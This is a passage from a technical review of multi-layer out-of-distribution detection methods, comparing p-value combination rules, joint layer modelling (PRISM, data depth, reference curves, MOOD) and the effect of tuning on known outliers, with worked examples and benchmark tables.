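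Using all layers gave 96.4%, compared with 64.7% for the best single layer. The single-layer versions used only the inputs to the final pooling step, or the inputs or outputs of the final classifier, so the comparison doesn't include any early or middle layer on its own. Earlier layers add a great deal on this benchmark, but one well-chosen early layer might have closed much of the gap.

Haroush and colleagues also tried Fisher's rule with other layer scores on the same 18 tests. It averaged 54.6% with raw sums of Gram-matrix entries, 86.7% with Mahalanobis distances, 89.3% with a version of the Gram-matrix deviations, and 91.7% with the same deviation measure applied to channel maxima. The layer score therefore mattered much more than the choice between Fisher's and Simes's rules. The Mahalanobis result also suggests that p-values can replace learned weights without much loss. Lee and colleagues'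 detector, which learns its layer weights and also slightly alters each input, averaged 83.9% in one of Haroush and colleagues' comparisons and 86.1% in another.

Giving the last layer more weight in Fisher's sum improved detection of near-OOD images, where CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were each other's outliers, but made detection worse in general. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, a large weight reduced the detection rate at 5% false alarms to zero. This happened because the p-values were coarse, which is a practical limit on any detector of this kind. With 100 channels in the last layer and 500 images per class, many ID images and outliers got the same extreme value, so no threshold could separate them.

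The benchmark figures come with no guarantee, because Haroush and colleagues estimated all the distributions on training images to match earlier work, then set the threshold on ID test images. They ran a valid version separately, with 800 held-out images per class for the last step and 200 more to check the false alarms. The p-values of the ID images were close to uniform, as they should be. This experiment left out CIFAR-100, which had too few held-out images. On the other 12 tests, detection averaged 98.1%, the same as for the benchmark version.

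### How much the combining rule matters

Li and colleagues compared several rules for combining p-values on a ResNet, using the distance to the 50th-nearest ID image as each layer's score. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which flags the same inputs as Simes's rule. The table shows detection rates averaged over five outlier sets, calculated from the paper's rates of missed outliers.

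| Rule | CIFAR-10 detection rate | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 detection rate | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 75.9% | 95.8% | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Simes | 89.3% | 84.5% | 54.4% | 88.8% |
| Simes with the correction | 89.4% | 84.3% | 54.5% | 87.9% |
| Cauchy | 90.5% | 97.8% | 58.4% | 92.8% |
| Fisher | 92.5% | 96.9% | 65.2% | 93.3% |

Fisher's rule has the highest detection rates, but Li and colleagues describe using it with the chi-square threshold, which produces too many false alarms when layers are correlated. This may explain some of its lead. Measured by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, the Cauchy rule is better on CIFAR-10 and Fisher's is slightly better on CIFAR-100.

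One result suggests that the false alarm rates were indeed too high. With textures as outliers for CIFAR-10, Simes's rule has a listed detection rate of 79.3% and an AUROC of 65.3%. If 79.3% of outliers scored higher than 95% of ID images, the AUROC would be at least 75.3%. So either at least 18% of ID images were above the threshold, or the two figures were computed from different scores. The large gain over using the last layer alone is probably real for Fisher's rule and the Cauchy rule, since their AUROC rose too, but the detection rates are a poor guide to which rule is best.

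The gains were much smaller when the layer score came from class outputs. On a network with classifiers at several depths, Fisher's rule raised the average detection rate of an energy score from 68.0% to 70.9% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 65.9% to 60.0% on house-number images.

Magesh and colleagues' results suggest that the rule matters less than the scores it combines. They sort $K$ p-values and flag an input if, for any $i$,

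$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{\alpha\, i}{K\,(1+\varepsilon)\big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K\big)}$$

This is the corrected Simes rule with an extra safety margin, $\varepsilon$. The ResNet detector combined 11 scores: Mahalanobis distances and Gram-matrix deviations from five layers each, and an energy score from the output. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a 5% limit on false alarms, a single score can trigger an alarm on its own only if its p-value is below about 0.00075. A p-value that small requires more than 1,300 calibration images.

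They combined the Gram-matrix deviations across layers both by this rule and by adding them, for 16 combinations of network, ID data and outliers. In their tables, the detection rates at a 10% false alarm rate differed by less than one percentage point in 15 of the 16 cases, and by three points in the other.

Combining different kinds of score had a larger effect. On a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the energy score alone detected between 42.4% and 96.9% of outliers, depending on the outlier set, and the Gram-matrix sum detected between 80.0% and 90.0%. All nine scores combined detected between 94.6% and 97.8%. Which scores triggered alarms also depended on the outliers. On the ResNet, both scores at the fourth layer were more useful for detecting house numbers than scenes, while the Mahalanobis distances at the second, third and fifth layers helped detect scenes but helped little with house numbers.

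Magesh and colleagues also report that their rule does much better than "naive averaging", with 97.1% compared with 81.1% for house numbers on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. But the rule they call averaging is a majority vote, which flags an input only if at least half of its scores exceed their thresholds. It misses any outlier that disturbs only a minority of layers, and the comparison is little evidence of how well adding scaled scores would work.

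### Pairs of layers and joint p-values

Merging p-values computed separately for each layer ignores unusual combinations of scores. If two layers almost always agree, a high score at one and a low score at the other may be unusual together, even though each score is common on its own. Raghuram and colleagues tried to detect such combinations in two ways.

Their layer score looks at the classes of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours. If $k_i$ neighbours belong to class $i$, and ID inputs with the same predicted class have an average share $\pi_i$ of neighbours from class $i$, the score is

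$$s_\ell(x)=\sum_i k_i\ln\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

Suppose nine of an input's ten neighbours normally come from the predicted class and one from another. An input with that split scores 0, and an input with five neighbours from each class scores 5.1.

The first version of the detector computes a p-value for every layer and every pair of layers, then combines them all with Fisher's rule. The p-value of a pair is the share of in-distribution inputs that score at least as high as the test input at both layers. On the CIFAR-10 network, eight layers give 28 pairs, so there are 36 p-values in all. These cannot be independent, since every layer contributes to eight of them.

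The pair values are also not valid p-values. A valid p-value is below 5% for at most 5% of ID inputs. If two layers are independent, the value for the pair is the product of their two p-values, which is below 5% for about 20% of ID inputs. Haroush and colleagues criticise the detector for ignoring dependence and conclude that its output is not a valid p-value. Raghuram and colleagues set the final threshold on ID data, which largely corrects the false alarm rate, so the output is best understood as an ordinary anomaly score.

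The second version treats an input's layer scores as one vector, so it needs no combination rule. It measures the vector's average distance to nearby score vectors of ID inputs. The joint p-value is the share of ID inputs for which this distance is at least as large. This method makes no assumption about dependence between layers, and it can flag a rare combination of individually ordinary scores. It can also flag an input whose scores are all unusually low, because the distance doesn't distinguish low scores from high ones.

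Both versions beat two other detectors that use no outliers, on handwritten digits with letters as outliers and on CIFAR-10 with house numbers or CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. Neither matched Lee and colleagues' feature ensemble, which was trained on other classes from the same outlier datasets. Raghuram and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of the p-values, which tolerates positive dependence better than Fisher's rule. It performed about as well as Fisher's rule or slightly worse, which again suggests that dependence affects the validity of the threshold more than the ranking of inputs.

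### A test that abstains by default

Dziedzic and colleagues' detector, p-DkNN, abstains unless the evidence favours one class, whereas most detectors presume that an input is in-distribution until they find evidence against it. At each layer, p-DkNN finds the nearest held-out images and tests whether those from one class are closer on average than those from another. It corrects the p-values for the number of tests, averages them over layers, doubles the result, and averages again over the competing classes. A low final value means that the input clearly belongs with one class, and p-DkNN accepts the classifier's answer only if the value for some class is low enough to meet the chosen level.

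The design is meant to limit the more dangerous error, accepting an outlier. But the hypothesis it tests is that no class is closer than the others, and an outlier far from all the data can still be closest to one class. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore add a second check, which rejects inputs too far from the region that the predicted class occupies. In a test with three clusters of artificial data, they placed outliers well beyond one cluster. The detector rejected all of them, but every rejection came from the distance check rather than the p-values.

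In practice, the averaging rule was as conservative as calculated for independent layers. A strict version of p-DkNN rejected 10% of ordinary handwritten digits, although the classifier was about 99% accurate on them. Dziedzic and colleagues loosened some of the corrections and gave late layers more weight. With unequal weights, the multiplier is the smaller of 2 and 1 divided by the largest weight, so giving one layer 80% of the weight reduces it from 2 to 1.25.

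p-DkNN had mixed results when each detector was set to accept about the same share of ID images. With handwritten digits as ID data, it wrongly accepted 18.2% of images of letters, compared with 20.0% for the network's own confidence and 23.5% for an earlier nearest-neighbour method. With traffic signs as ID data and CIFAR-10 images as outliers, p-DkNN wrongly accepted 26.9% of the outliers, more than the 16.9% for the network's own confidence.

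### What the guarantee covers

Except for p-DkNN, these methods offer a conditional guarantee about false alarms on ID data. The usual guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets, not for the particular set a designer has. With 99 calibration inputs, a 5% test based on one p-value has a true false alarm rate above 7% for about one set in six. With 5,000 inputs, the rate rarely differs from 5% by more than half a percentage point.

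Magesh and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee. If the calibration set is large enough, a detector calibrated on that particular set keeps its false alarm rate below the limit with a chosen high probability. The margin $\varepsilon$ makes this possible. In their experiments, the measured rates stayed below the limit, sometimes well below it. However, they took the calibration images from the ID training data, which the pretrained classifiers had presumably seen, so the theorem may not strictly apply to those experiments.

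Comparing an input only with its predicted class weakens the guarantee, because the prediction may be wrong. Haroush and colleagues show that the false alarm rate is at most the classifier's error rate plus $\alpha$ times its accuracy. For a 5% test and a 95% accurate classifier, the limit is 9.75%. Using the highest p-value over all classes restores the 5% limit, but the test then misses any outlier that looks normal for even one class.

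The guarantee also requires future ID inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A new scanner in a hospital could raise the false alarm rate even if the patient population stayed the same. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that are flagged, not the share of alarms that are wrong. At a 5% false alarm rate, if one input in a thousand is an outlier, even a detector that catches every outlier will be right in only about 2% of its alarms.

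No comparable guarantee exists for detection. A detector that ignored its input and flagged 5% of images at random would satisfy the false-alarm limit. Magesh and colleagues state that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without prior information about the possible outliers. They give an example with two independent, standardised scores. If an outlier raises both scores by 1, a 5% test on their sum detects 41% of such outliers and Simes's rule detects 32%. If it raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, Simes's rule detects 17%, but the sum detects 5% because it has the same distribution as for ID data.

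## Can the layers be modelled jointly instead of scored one by one?

Raghuram and colleagues' joint p-value can flag an unusual combination of layer scores that summing them would miss. Other joint detectors also learn from in-distribution data which combinations are normal. Some model the vector of layer scores, and others merge the layers' activations and compute a single score from the result.

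### What a sum misses

Suppose two layers have standardised, normally distributed ID scores with a correlation of 0.9. An input scores 1.5 at the first layer and −1.5 at the second. Neither score is rare, since about 7% of ID inputs score above 1.5 and 7% score below −1.5. The sum is zero, which is average. But the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}\approx 0.45$ on ID inputs, so a gap of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean.

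The Mahalanobis distance detects this if it is applied to the vector of layer scores $s$ instead of to activations. If ID score vectors have mean $m$ and covariance $S$, then

$$D^2(s)=(s-m)^{\top}S^{-1}(s-m)=\max_w\frac{\big(w^{\top}(s-m)\big)^2}{w^{\top}S\,w}$$

The right-hand side is the square of the largest number of standard deviations between the input and the ID mean on any weighted sum of the scores. The joint distance in effect chooses the weighted sum that best separates each input from the ID mean and needs only ID data, whereas logistic regression uses known outliers to fit one weighted sum for all inputs. In the example, the joint distance is 45, and only 5% of ID inputs exceed 6.0.

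The table compares the sum with the joint distance at a 5% false alarm rate, for three kinds of outlier.

| Change in the average scores | Sum | Joint distance |
|---|---|---|
| First rises by 1.5 | 19% | 88% |
| First rises by 0.75, second falls by 0.75 | 5% | 86% |
| Both rise by 1.5 | 46% | 26% |

The joint distance does worse in the last row because it increases with deviations in any direction. Some of its false alarms are inputs whose scores are mismatched or unusually low, which leaves fewer false alarms for inputs that score high at both layers. Joint modelling therefore helps only if outliers break the usual pattern between layers, which has to be tested experimentally.

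### Score vectors from text encoders

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* tests joint detectors on classifiers built from text encoders such as BERT. The method has four steps:

1. At every layer, score the input separately against the training examples of each class. With 12 layers and 77 classes, this gives a matrix of 924 scores.
2. Compute the same scores for the training examples.
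3. For each class, fit an anomaly detector to the score vectors of that class's own examples, with one entry per layer. Use it to score the input's vector for that class.
4. Take the lowest result over the classes, because an ID input should look normal for at least one of them.

The paper tries three layer scores: the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine similarity to the closest training text, and a data depth. The cosine score ignores classes, so it gives one vector instead of a matrix. The data depth projects the data onto random directions and measures how near the input lies to the edge of the training examples. The anomaly detectors include an isolation forest and the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The paper also uses the three layer scores as detectors by applying them to score vectors.

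The experiments cover about 180 pairs of ID and outlier datasets in four languages, with 2 to 150 classes. The table gives the average AUROC. The oracle uses the test outliers to pick the best single layer.

| Layer score | Last layer | Mean of all layers | Isolation forest | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 92% | 74% | 94% | 95% |
| Cosine similarity | 92% | 93% | 94% | 97% |
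| Data depth | 66% | 84% | 89% | 90% |

The isolation forest beat the last layer with all three layer scores and came within three points of the oracle. Part of its advantage over the plain mean may come from scaling, since its random splits don't depend on the size of each layer's scores.

The best combination applied data depth to vectors of cosine similarities. Its AUROC was 99%, compared with the oracle's 97%, so no choice of a single layer could have matched it. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the layers carry useful information together. But data depth reached only 81% on Mahalanobis scores and 82% on depth scores. The paper identified the successful pairing from test results, so a designer without outliers to test on would have had no clear reason to choose it.

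In the paper, fitting one detector to the whole matrix instead of keeping the classes separate also lowered the isolation forest's average AUROC over the three layer scores from 92% to 83%, and the local outlier factor's to 50%, which is chance. Combining layers brought no improvement for a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR images, because the last layer was already so good.

Held-out texts would be a safer reference than the training texts used here, as with other layer scores. This matters most for cosine similarity, because every training text is its own closest match unless the calculation excludes it.

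### Scores as a curve across depth

In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023) plot an image's layer scores against depth and treat them as a curve. They argue that in-distribution images follow a typical path through the network and that outliers deviate from it.

Their layer score measures how far the activations extend in the direction of each class mean, weighted by the probability $p_c(x)$ that the network gives to the class:

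$$t_\ell(x)=\sum_c p_c(x)\,\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert\cos\angle\big(f_\ell(x),\hat\mu_{\ell,c}\big)$$

They divide each layer's score by its highest value on the training data, $M_\ell$, and average the scaled training curves to get a reference curve $\bar t_\ell$. A new image's typicality is the product of its curve and the reference, added up over the layers:

$$\mathrm{typicality}(x)=\sum_\ell \bar t_\ell\,\frac{t_\ell(x)}{M_\ell}$$

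Low typicality marks an outlier, so the anomaly score is the negative of this sum.

As Dadalto and colleagues note, this is equivalent to a linear model. It is a weighted sum whose weights come from ID data, and like any other sum, it can give different curves the same score. Suppose the reference curve has the values 0.8 and 0.4 at two layers. An image that matches it exactly has a typicality of 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8. An image with the values 0.5 and 1.0, which rises where the reference falls, also gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.8. The order of the layers doesn't affect the result, so the score makes little use of the idea of a curve.

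They also tried detectors that model the score vector jointly. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate for a DenseNet trained on ImageNet.

| Detector | Plants | SUN scenes | Places scenes | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 78.9% | 61.9% | 51.6% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Reference curve | 65.7% | 68.0% | 52.4% | 88.3% | 68.6% |
| One-class support vector machine | 64.2% | 54.0% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 60.8% |
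| Isolation forest | 60.3% | 46.9% | 36.3% | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.1% | 26.6% | 20.8% | 73.5% | 40.3% |

The three joint detectors at the bottom beat the last hidden layer only on textures, which conflicts with the results on text. Dadalto and colleagues suggest that joint detectors fail because the layer scores depend on one another in sequence. That explanation is doubtful, since the Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between layers and did worst. The joint detectors may instead have failed because they compared every image with one reference for the whole dataset, which also hurt performance on text. They also penalise images that look unusually typical, while the reference curve does not.

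The weighted sum did well on some networks. On a ResNet-50 it detected 74.5% of outliers on average, compared with 67.8% for the best of twelve other detectors. On a vision transformer it detected 44.7%, compared with 58.8% for the best other detector. Using Mahalanobis distances as the layer scores raised the transformer figure to 56.1%.

### Averaging the layers of a sentence encoder

Reducing each layer's activations to one score discards most of their information. Merging the activations across layers before scoring keeps more of it, and the detector then computes only one score.

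The layers of a transformer usually have the same width, so the simplest way to merge them is to average their vectors. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) does this for text. Its method, Avg-Avg, averages the vectors of all tokens within each layer, averages the results over all layers, and computes one Mahalanobis distance. This replaces the usual practice of taking the last layer's vector for a marker token that the encoder adds at the start of each text.

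The table shows the average AUROC for the encoder RoBERTa on four ID datasets.

| | Last layer | Average of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Marker token | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| Average of all tokens | 97.0% | 99.3% |

Either kind of averaging helps slightly on its own, but the two together help much more. Choosing particular layers adds little. For a sentiment classifier for short texts, the best subset that Chen and colleagues found using the test data had seven layers and beat the average of all twelve by only 0.3 points.

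Most of the gain is on covariate shifts, which Chen and colleagues call background shifts. With the same sentiment classifier, AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6% for a set of film reviews and from 75.5% to 82.3% for customer reviews. Both sets involve the same task as the training data but differ from it in style and length. On two tests with new classes in otherwise similar text, AUROC rose by only 0.4 and 0.3 points.

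Text length may explain part of this. A simple classifier could recover a sentence's length from the averaged vector with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 48.6% from the usual vector. The film reviews may therefore stand out partly because of their length, even though the classifier being monitored might handle them well. As with Lambert and colleagues' brain scans from another hospital, some of the measured improvement could come from alarms that a user doesn't want.

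Merging the layers before scoring them does not always improve detection. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* also tests an earlier method that merges layers with power means, a family of averages that includes the ordinary mean. With the Mahalanobis distance, this method had an average AUROC of 80%, compared with 92% for the last layer alone.

### PRISM: one model for all the layers

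Averaging the layers' vectors requires them to be the same length, and it lets opposite changes at two layers cancel. Placing the vectors end to end avoids both problems but produces a very long vector. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents PRISM, a detector for image networks that reduces this vector to a manageable size. Krumpl et al. designed PRISM to use only in-distribution (ID) data after finding that learned layer weights changed with the outliers used to fit them.

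1. Average-pool the activations at several depths. For a ResNet, these are the outputs of its four stages.
2. Rescale each layer's vector to length one, then join the vectors into a single vector $z(x)$.
3. Find the 512 directions in which the joined vectors of ID images vary most, using principal component analysis. These directions form the columns of a matrix $W$ and span the principal subspace.
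4. Subtract the ID mean $\mu$ and project the vector onto the subspace: $u(x)=W^{\top}\big(z(x)-\mu\big)$.
5. Compute the usual Mahalanobis score, with $u(x)$ in place of one layer's activations, and call it $s_{\text{proj}}(x)$.
6. Compute the residual energy, the squared length of the part outside the subspace:

$$s_{\text{res}}(x)=\lVert z(x)-\mu\rVert^2-\lVert u(x)\rVert^2$$

7. Multiply the two to get the anomaly score, $s_{\text{proj}}(x)\,s_{\text{res}}(x)$.

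PRISM can detect a broken relationship between layers because the directions in step 3 can mix channels from different layers. In the example with two correlated scores, both scores rise together along the direction of largest variance. The direction in which they differ accounts for only 5% of the variance and would be part of the residual. The input with scores of 1.5 and −1.5 would have a residual energy of 4.5, which is 45 times the ID average.

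Multiplying the two parts needs no balancing weight, since doubling either part doubles every input's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. But a low value in one part can hide a high value in the other. In the two-layer example, the mismatched input lies at the centre of the subspace, so its projected distance is zero and so is the product. With 512 directions, a distance near zero is very unlikely, but an unusually small distance within the subspace would still lower an outlier's score.

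Krumpl and colleagues tested the two parts separately on ImageNet, a group of medical datasets, and industrial images of items such as almonds and wheat. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | ImageNet | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected distance only | 89.9% | 91.4% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
| Residual energy only | 76.4% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| Product | 89.9% | 94.9% | 95.7% | 93.5% |

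Of the two parts, the residual performs better on medical images but far worse on ImageNet. The product performs close to the better part on each benchmark, so it mainly protects against relying on the wrong one.

A second set of tests bears directly on whether joint modelling helps. All the figures are average AUROC over the same three benchmarks.

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last hidden layer, using Müller and Hein's method | 88.4% |
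| The same method at each layer, with equal weights | 90.1% |
| One Mahalanobis distance on the joined vector | 92.8% |
| Projected distance and residual, scaled and added | 93.2% |
| PRISM | 93.5% |
| PRISM without rescaling each layer in step 2 | 87.9% |

Modelling the joined vector was 2.7 points better than scoring the layers separately. This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, but scaling could account for some of the gap if Krumpl and colleagues did not standardise the layer scores first. They say only that the separate version uses uniform aggregation. Scale does matter within PRISM, which loses 5.6 points without the rescaling in step 2. The subspace and the residual add less than one point to the joined vector's result.

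PRISM had the highest average AUROC of the 23 detectors Krumpl and colleagues compared. It also needs little tuning. Its average AUROC stayed between 93.0% and 93.5% whether it kept 128, 256, 512 or 768 directions. The largest change was on medical images, where keeping 768 directions scored 1.8 points below keeping 256. They measured these differences on test outliers, but the differences are too small for picking the best setting to have inflated the results much.

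### Picking one level for each input

*MOOD* (multi-level out-of-distribution detection; Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) uses a network with five classifiers, called exits, at different depths. For each image, the detector picks one exit rather than merging layers, and it saves computation by not running the deeper layers.

The choice depends on how complex the image is, as measured by the size of its losslessly compressed file. If $c(x)$ is this size divided by the largest size among ID images, and the network has $k$ exits, the exit is

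$$I(x)=\min\big(\lceil k\,c(x)\rceil,\ k\big)$$

Lin and colleagues use an image's compressed size to decide at which exit it leaves the network. With five exits, an image that compresses to 35% of the largest size leaves at the second, because 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 rounds up to 2. They chose this rule because they found simple outliers, such as handwritten digits, easiest to detect at early exits and complex scenes at later ones. They did not use the network's confidence to pick the exit, since deeper and more confident layers were not always better at detecting outliers.

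Each exit computes an energy score from its class outputs $g_{i,j}(x)$, one for each class $j$:

$$E_i(x)=-\log\sum_j e^{\,g_{i,j}(x)}$$

Typical energies differ between exits, so the detector subtracts each exit's ID average and applies one threshold to all exits. This is only part of the scaling that sums of layer scores need, because it aligns the averages but not the spreads. The false alarm rate can therefore still differ between exits.

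Over ten outlier sets with CIFAR-10 as ID data, MOOD averaged 91.3% AUROC, compared with 90.5% for an energy score at the last exit of the same network. With CIFAR-100, the averages were 85.0% and 84.5%. MOOD also used 22% less computation on average, and up to 71% less for simple images, with almost no change in classification accuracy. The main benefit is therefore speed. MOOD cannot combine weak evidence from several depths, and it relies on an image's complexity to indicate the best exit. An outlier with an ordinary file size but strange textures could go to a late exit that misses it.

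### Data, memory and time

The table summarises what each approach needs beyond an ordinary classifier. The time for score vectors excludes the layer scores themselves.

| Approach | ID data | Storage | Time per input | Choices left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score vectors with an isolation forest | Score vectors for every class | Statistics for every layer, and one forest per class | About 1 millisecond | Layer score, anomaly detector |
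| Reference curve | Class means, and a sample of training curves | Class means and one curve | One projection per layer and class | Layer score, pooling |
| Avg-Avg | Same as for one layer | Same as for one layer | Negligible | Which layers and tokens |
| PRISM | Up to 50,000 images | One projection, one set of class means, one covariance matrix | Under 1% more in batches of 16 or more | Layers, pooling, number of directions |
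| MOOD | Training data for a network with exits | One average per exit | 22% less on average | Number of exits, compression method |

Scoring every layer can take a lot of storage, depending on the score. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* defines the Mahalanobis score with a separate covariance matrix for each class at each layer. An encoder with 12 layers of 768 channels and 77 classes would need 924 matrices, or about 2.2 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Each class would also need more than 768 examples for its matrix to be invertible without a correction. Sharing one matrix per layer among all classes, as Lee and colleagues do, reduces the storage to about 28 megabytes.

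PRISM needs less memory than separate Mahalanobis detectors. The four stages of a ResNet-50 have 3,840 channels in all. With 1,000 classes, PRISM stores about 2.7 million numbers, while the separate detectors store 9.4 million because each stage has its own means and covariance matrix. The reference curve needs no covariance matrices, and Dadalto and colleagues report that 1% of the training curves was enough to estimate it.

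MOOD is the only one of these methods that can't be added to an existing network, because it needs one trained with several exits. Its complexity measure is also specific to images.

None of the methods needs outliers to fit weights, but the designer still has to choose among versions, and some choices matter far more than others. With Mahalanobis scores from text encoders, average AUROC ranged from 81% to 94% depending on the anomaly detector. Choosing the detector by testing on known outliers would bring back the dependence on outliers that joint modelling was meant to avoid.

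## Does tuning on known outliers inflate the reported results?

Critics of learned layer weights argue that the published figures are too high, because a researcher who fits the weights on outliers from one dataset and tests on other images from the same dataset learns little about how the detector handles new kinds of outliers. They also argue that learned weights transfer badly, so they may do worse than untuned weights on a new kind of outlier. Testing on new kinds of outliers would correct the inflated figures, but weights that transfer badly would still need replacing.

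Neither charge is about memorising particular images. The worry is that all the outliers in each experiment came from one source.

### A worked example

Suppose two layer scores each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and all scores are normally distributed. Known outliers raise only the first layer's average score, and unseen outliers raise only the second's, in each case by 3. The formula $w=S^{-1}\delta$ gives learned weights proportional to (2, −1). The earlier example of a negative weight used these weights, and they detected 97% of the known outliers and almost none of the unseen ones.

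AUROC shows that the threshold is not to blame. The combined score of a random outlier minus that of a random ID input is normally distributed, with mean $w^{\top}\delta$ and variance $2\,w^{\top}S\,w$, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^{\top}\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}S\,w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For the learned weights, $w^{\top}S\,w=4+1-2=3$. The known outliers raise the combined score by 6, which gives $\Phi(6/\sqrt6)=99\%$. The unseen outliers lower it by 3, which gives $\Phi(-3/\sqrt6)=11\%$. Equal weights also have $w^{\top}S\,w=3$, and both kinds of outlier raise their sum by 3, so the AUROC is 89% for each.

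The table also includes a weaker version of the known outliers, which raises the first score by only 1.5, and a detector that reads only the first layer.

| Outliers | Learned (2, −1) | First layer only (1, 0) | Equal (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score rises by 3 (known) | 99% | 98% | 89% |
| First score rises by 1.5 | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Second score rises by 3 | 11% | 50% | 89% |

On the weaker outliers, a reported figure of 99% would be 10 points too high, but the detector would still be a good choice because the learned weights are the best of the three. On the outliers that raise the second score, the reported result would be inflated and the detector would also be a poor choice. The learned weights subtract that score, so they rank these outliers as more normal than most ID inputs.

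Forbidding negative weights would prevent a below-chance result here. The best weights for the known outliers would then be (1, 0), which would lower AUROC by one point. The detector would still be useless against the unseen outliers.

The AUROC on a mixture of outliers is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts, so the learned weights beat equal weights only if at least 88% of future outliers are of the known kind. If the validation outliers had been an even mixture of both kinds, the regression would have learned equal weights, by symmetry, and reached 89% on each kind. Adding more images of the known kind instead would not have changed the result.

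### Lee and colleagues' two ways of tuning

The complaint about inflated results dates back to the introduction of the feature ensemble. A reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS 2018, a machine learning conference, wrote that researchers should run the whole evaluation as if they did not know what the outliers looked like. The reviewer argued that knowing this makes detection "just a typical toy problem of two class classification". The reviewer acknowledged that earlier papers had done the same, and credited Lee and colleagues with also including a test without real outliers. The reviewer thought performance in that test fell a little but remained very good, and that the paper should have given it more prominence.

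For that test, Lee and colleagues tuned every setting on ID images and on adversarial images made from them with a one-step attack. The table compares the resulting detection rates, at a 5% false-alarm rate, with those from tuning on real outliers.

| ID data | Outliers | DenseNet, real outliers | DenseNet, adversarial | ResNet, real outliers | ResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 90.8% | 89.6% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
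| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 95.0% | 94.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 82.5% | 62.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 86.6% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| House numbers | TinyImageNet | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
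| House numbers | LSUN scenes | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The average detection rate over all 18 tests fell from 94.7% to 86.2%, but five tests account for 95% of the total loss: the three on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, and the house-number tests on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet and the CIFAR-10 ResNet. In the other 13, the detection rate changed by less than 5 points, and in six of these it stayed the same or rose slightly. "A little" fairly describes most of the changes, but not those on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the detector went from missing about one house number in twelve to missing more than half.

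Lee and colleagues concluded, more favourably, that their detector keeps its performance when tuned without real outliers, and that it even beats ODIN tuned with them. It beat ODIN in 15 of the 18 tests, and the three exceptions all used house numbers as outliers. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, for example, ODIN tuned on real house numbers detected 62.7% of them, while the feature ensemble tuned on adversarial images detected 41.9%.

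Detection of house numbers may fall most because of how researchers prepared the other outliers. Wang and colleagues found jagged artefacts in shrunken photographs. These artefacts change fine pixel detail, as adversarial alterations do, so tuning on adversarial images might help the detector recognise TinyImageNet and LSUN but help little with house numbers. This can explain only part of the difference, since detection of LSUN scenes also fell by 34 points on the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

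The layer weights were probably not the only cause of the losses, because Lee and colleagues also retuned the size of the input nudge. ODIN has no layer weights, only two settings for its softening and its nudge. When they tuned it on adversarial images, its detection rate for house numbers on the CIFAR-100 ResNet still fell from 62.7% to 12.2%. That is worse than the 20.3% detected by the highest class probability, the untuned score that ODIN was meant to improve.

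This experiment is good evidence that the headline figures depend on having samples of the test outliers, since the networks and test images were the same in both columns. It is weaker evidence that learned weights are a bad choice, because Lee and colleagues did not test equal weights. We therefore can't tell from the table whether an untuned detector would have done better than one tuned on the wrong images.

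### How well do weights transfer?

Sastry and Oore make the strongest claim of poor transfer. They write that detectors tuned on known outliers do not transfer to other kinds of outlier or to other networks, so a user has to train a separate detector for every combination of ID data, outliers and network. They do not test this claim, which they use to motivate a method that needs no outliers.

Lee and colleagues measured something close to this for adversarial images. They fitted the feature ensemble to a one-step attack, tested it on three others, and compared the results with those of detectors fitted to each attack. Over 18 combinations of network, dataset and attack, the average AUROC fell by about 3 points, and in 14 of them the loss was under 2 points. So "does not transfer" is too strong as a general statement.

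The exceptions were large, though. One of the three attacks, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier err. Fitting to the one-step attack lowered the AUROC on DeepFool images from 91.6% to 78.1% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and from 95.7% to 72.2% on the house-number ResNet. In both cases the AUROC on the one-step attack was above 99.6%, so results on the known outliers did not reveal the failure.

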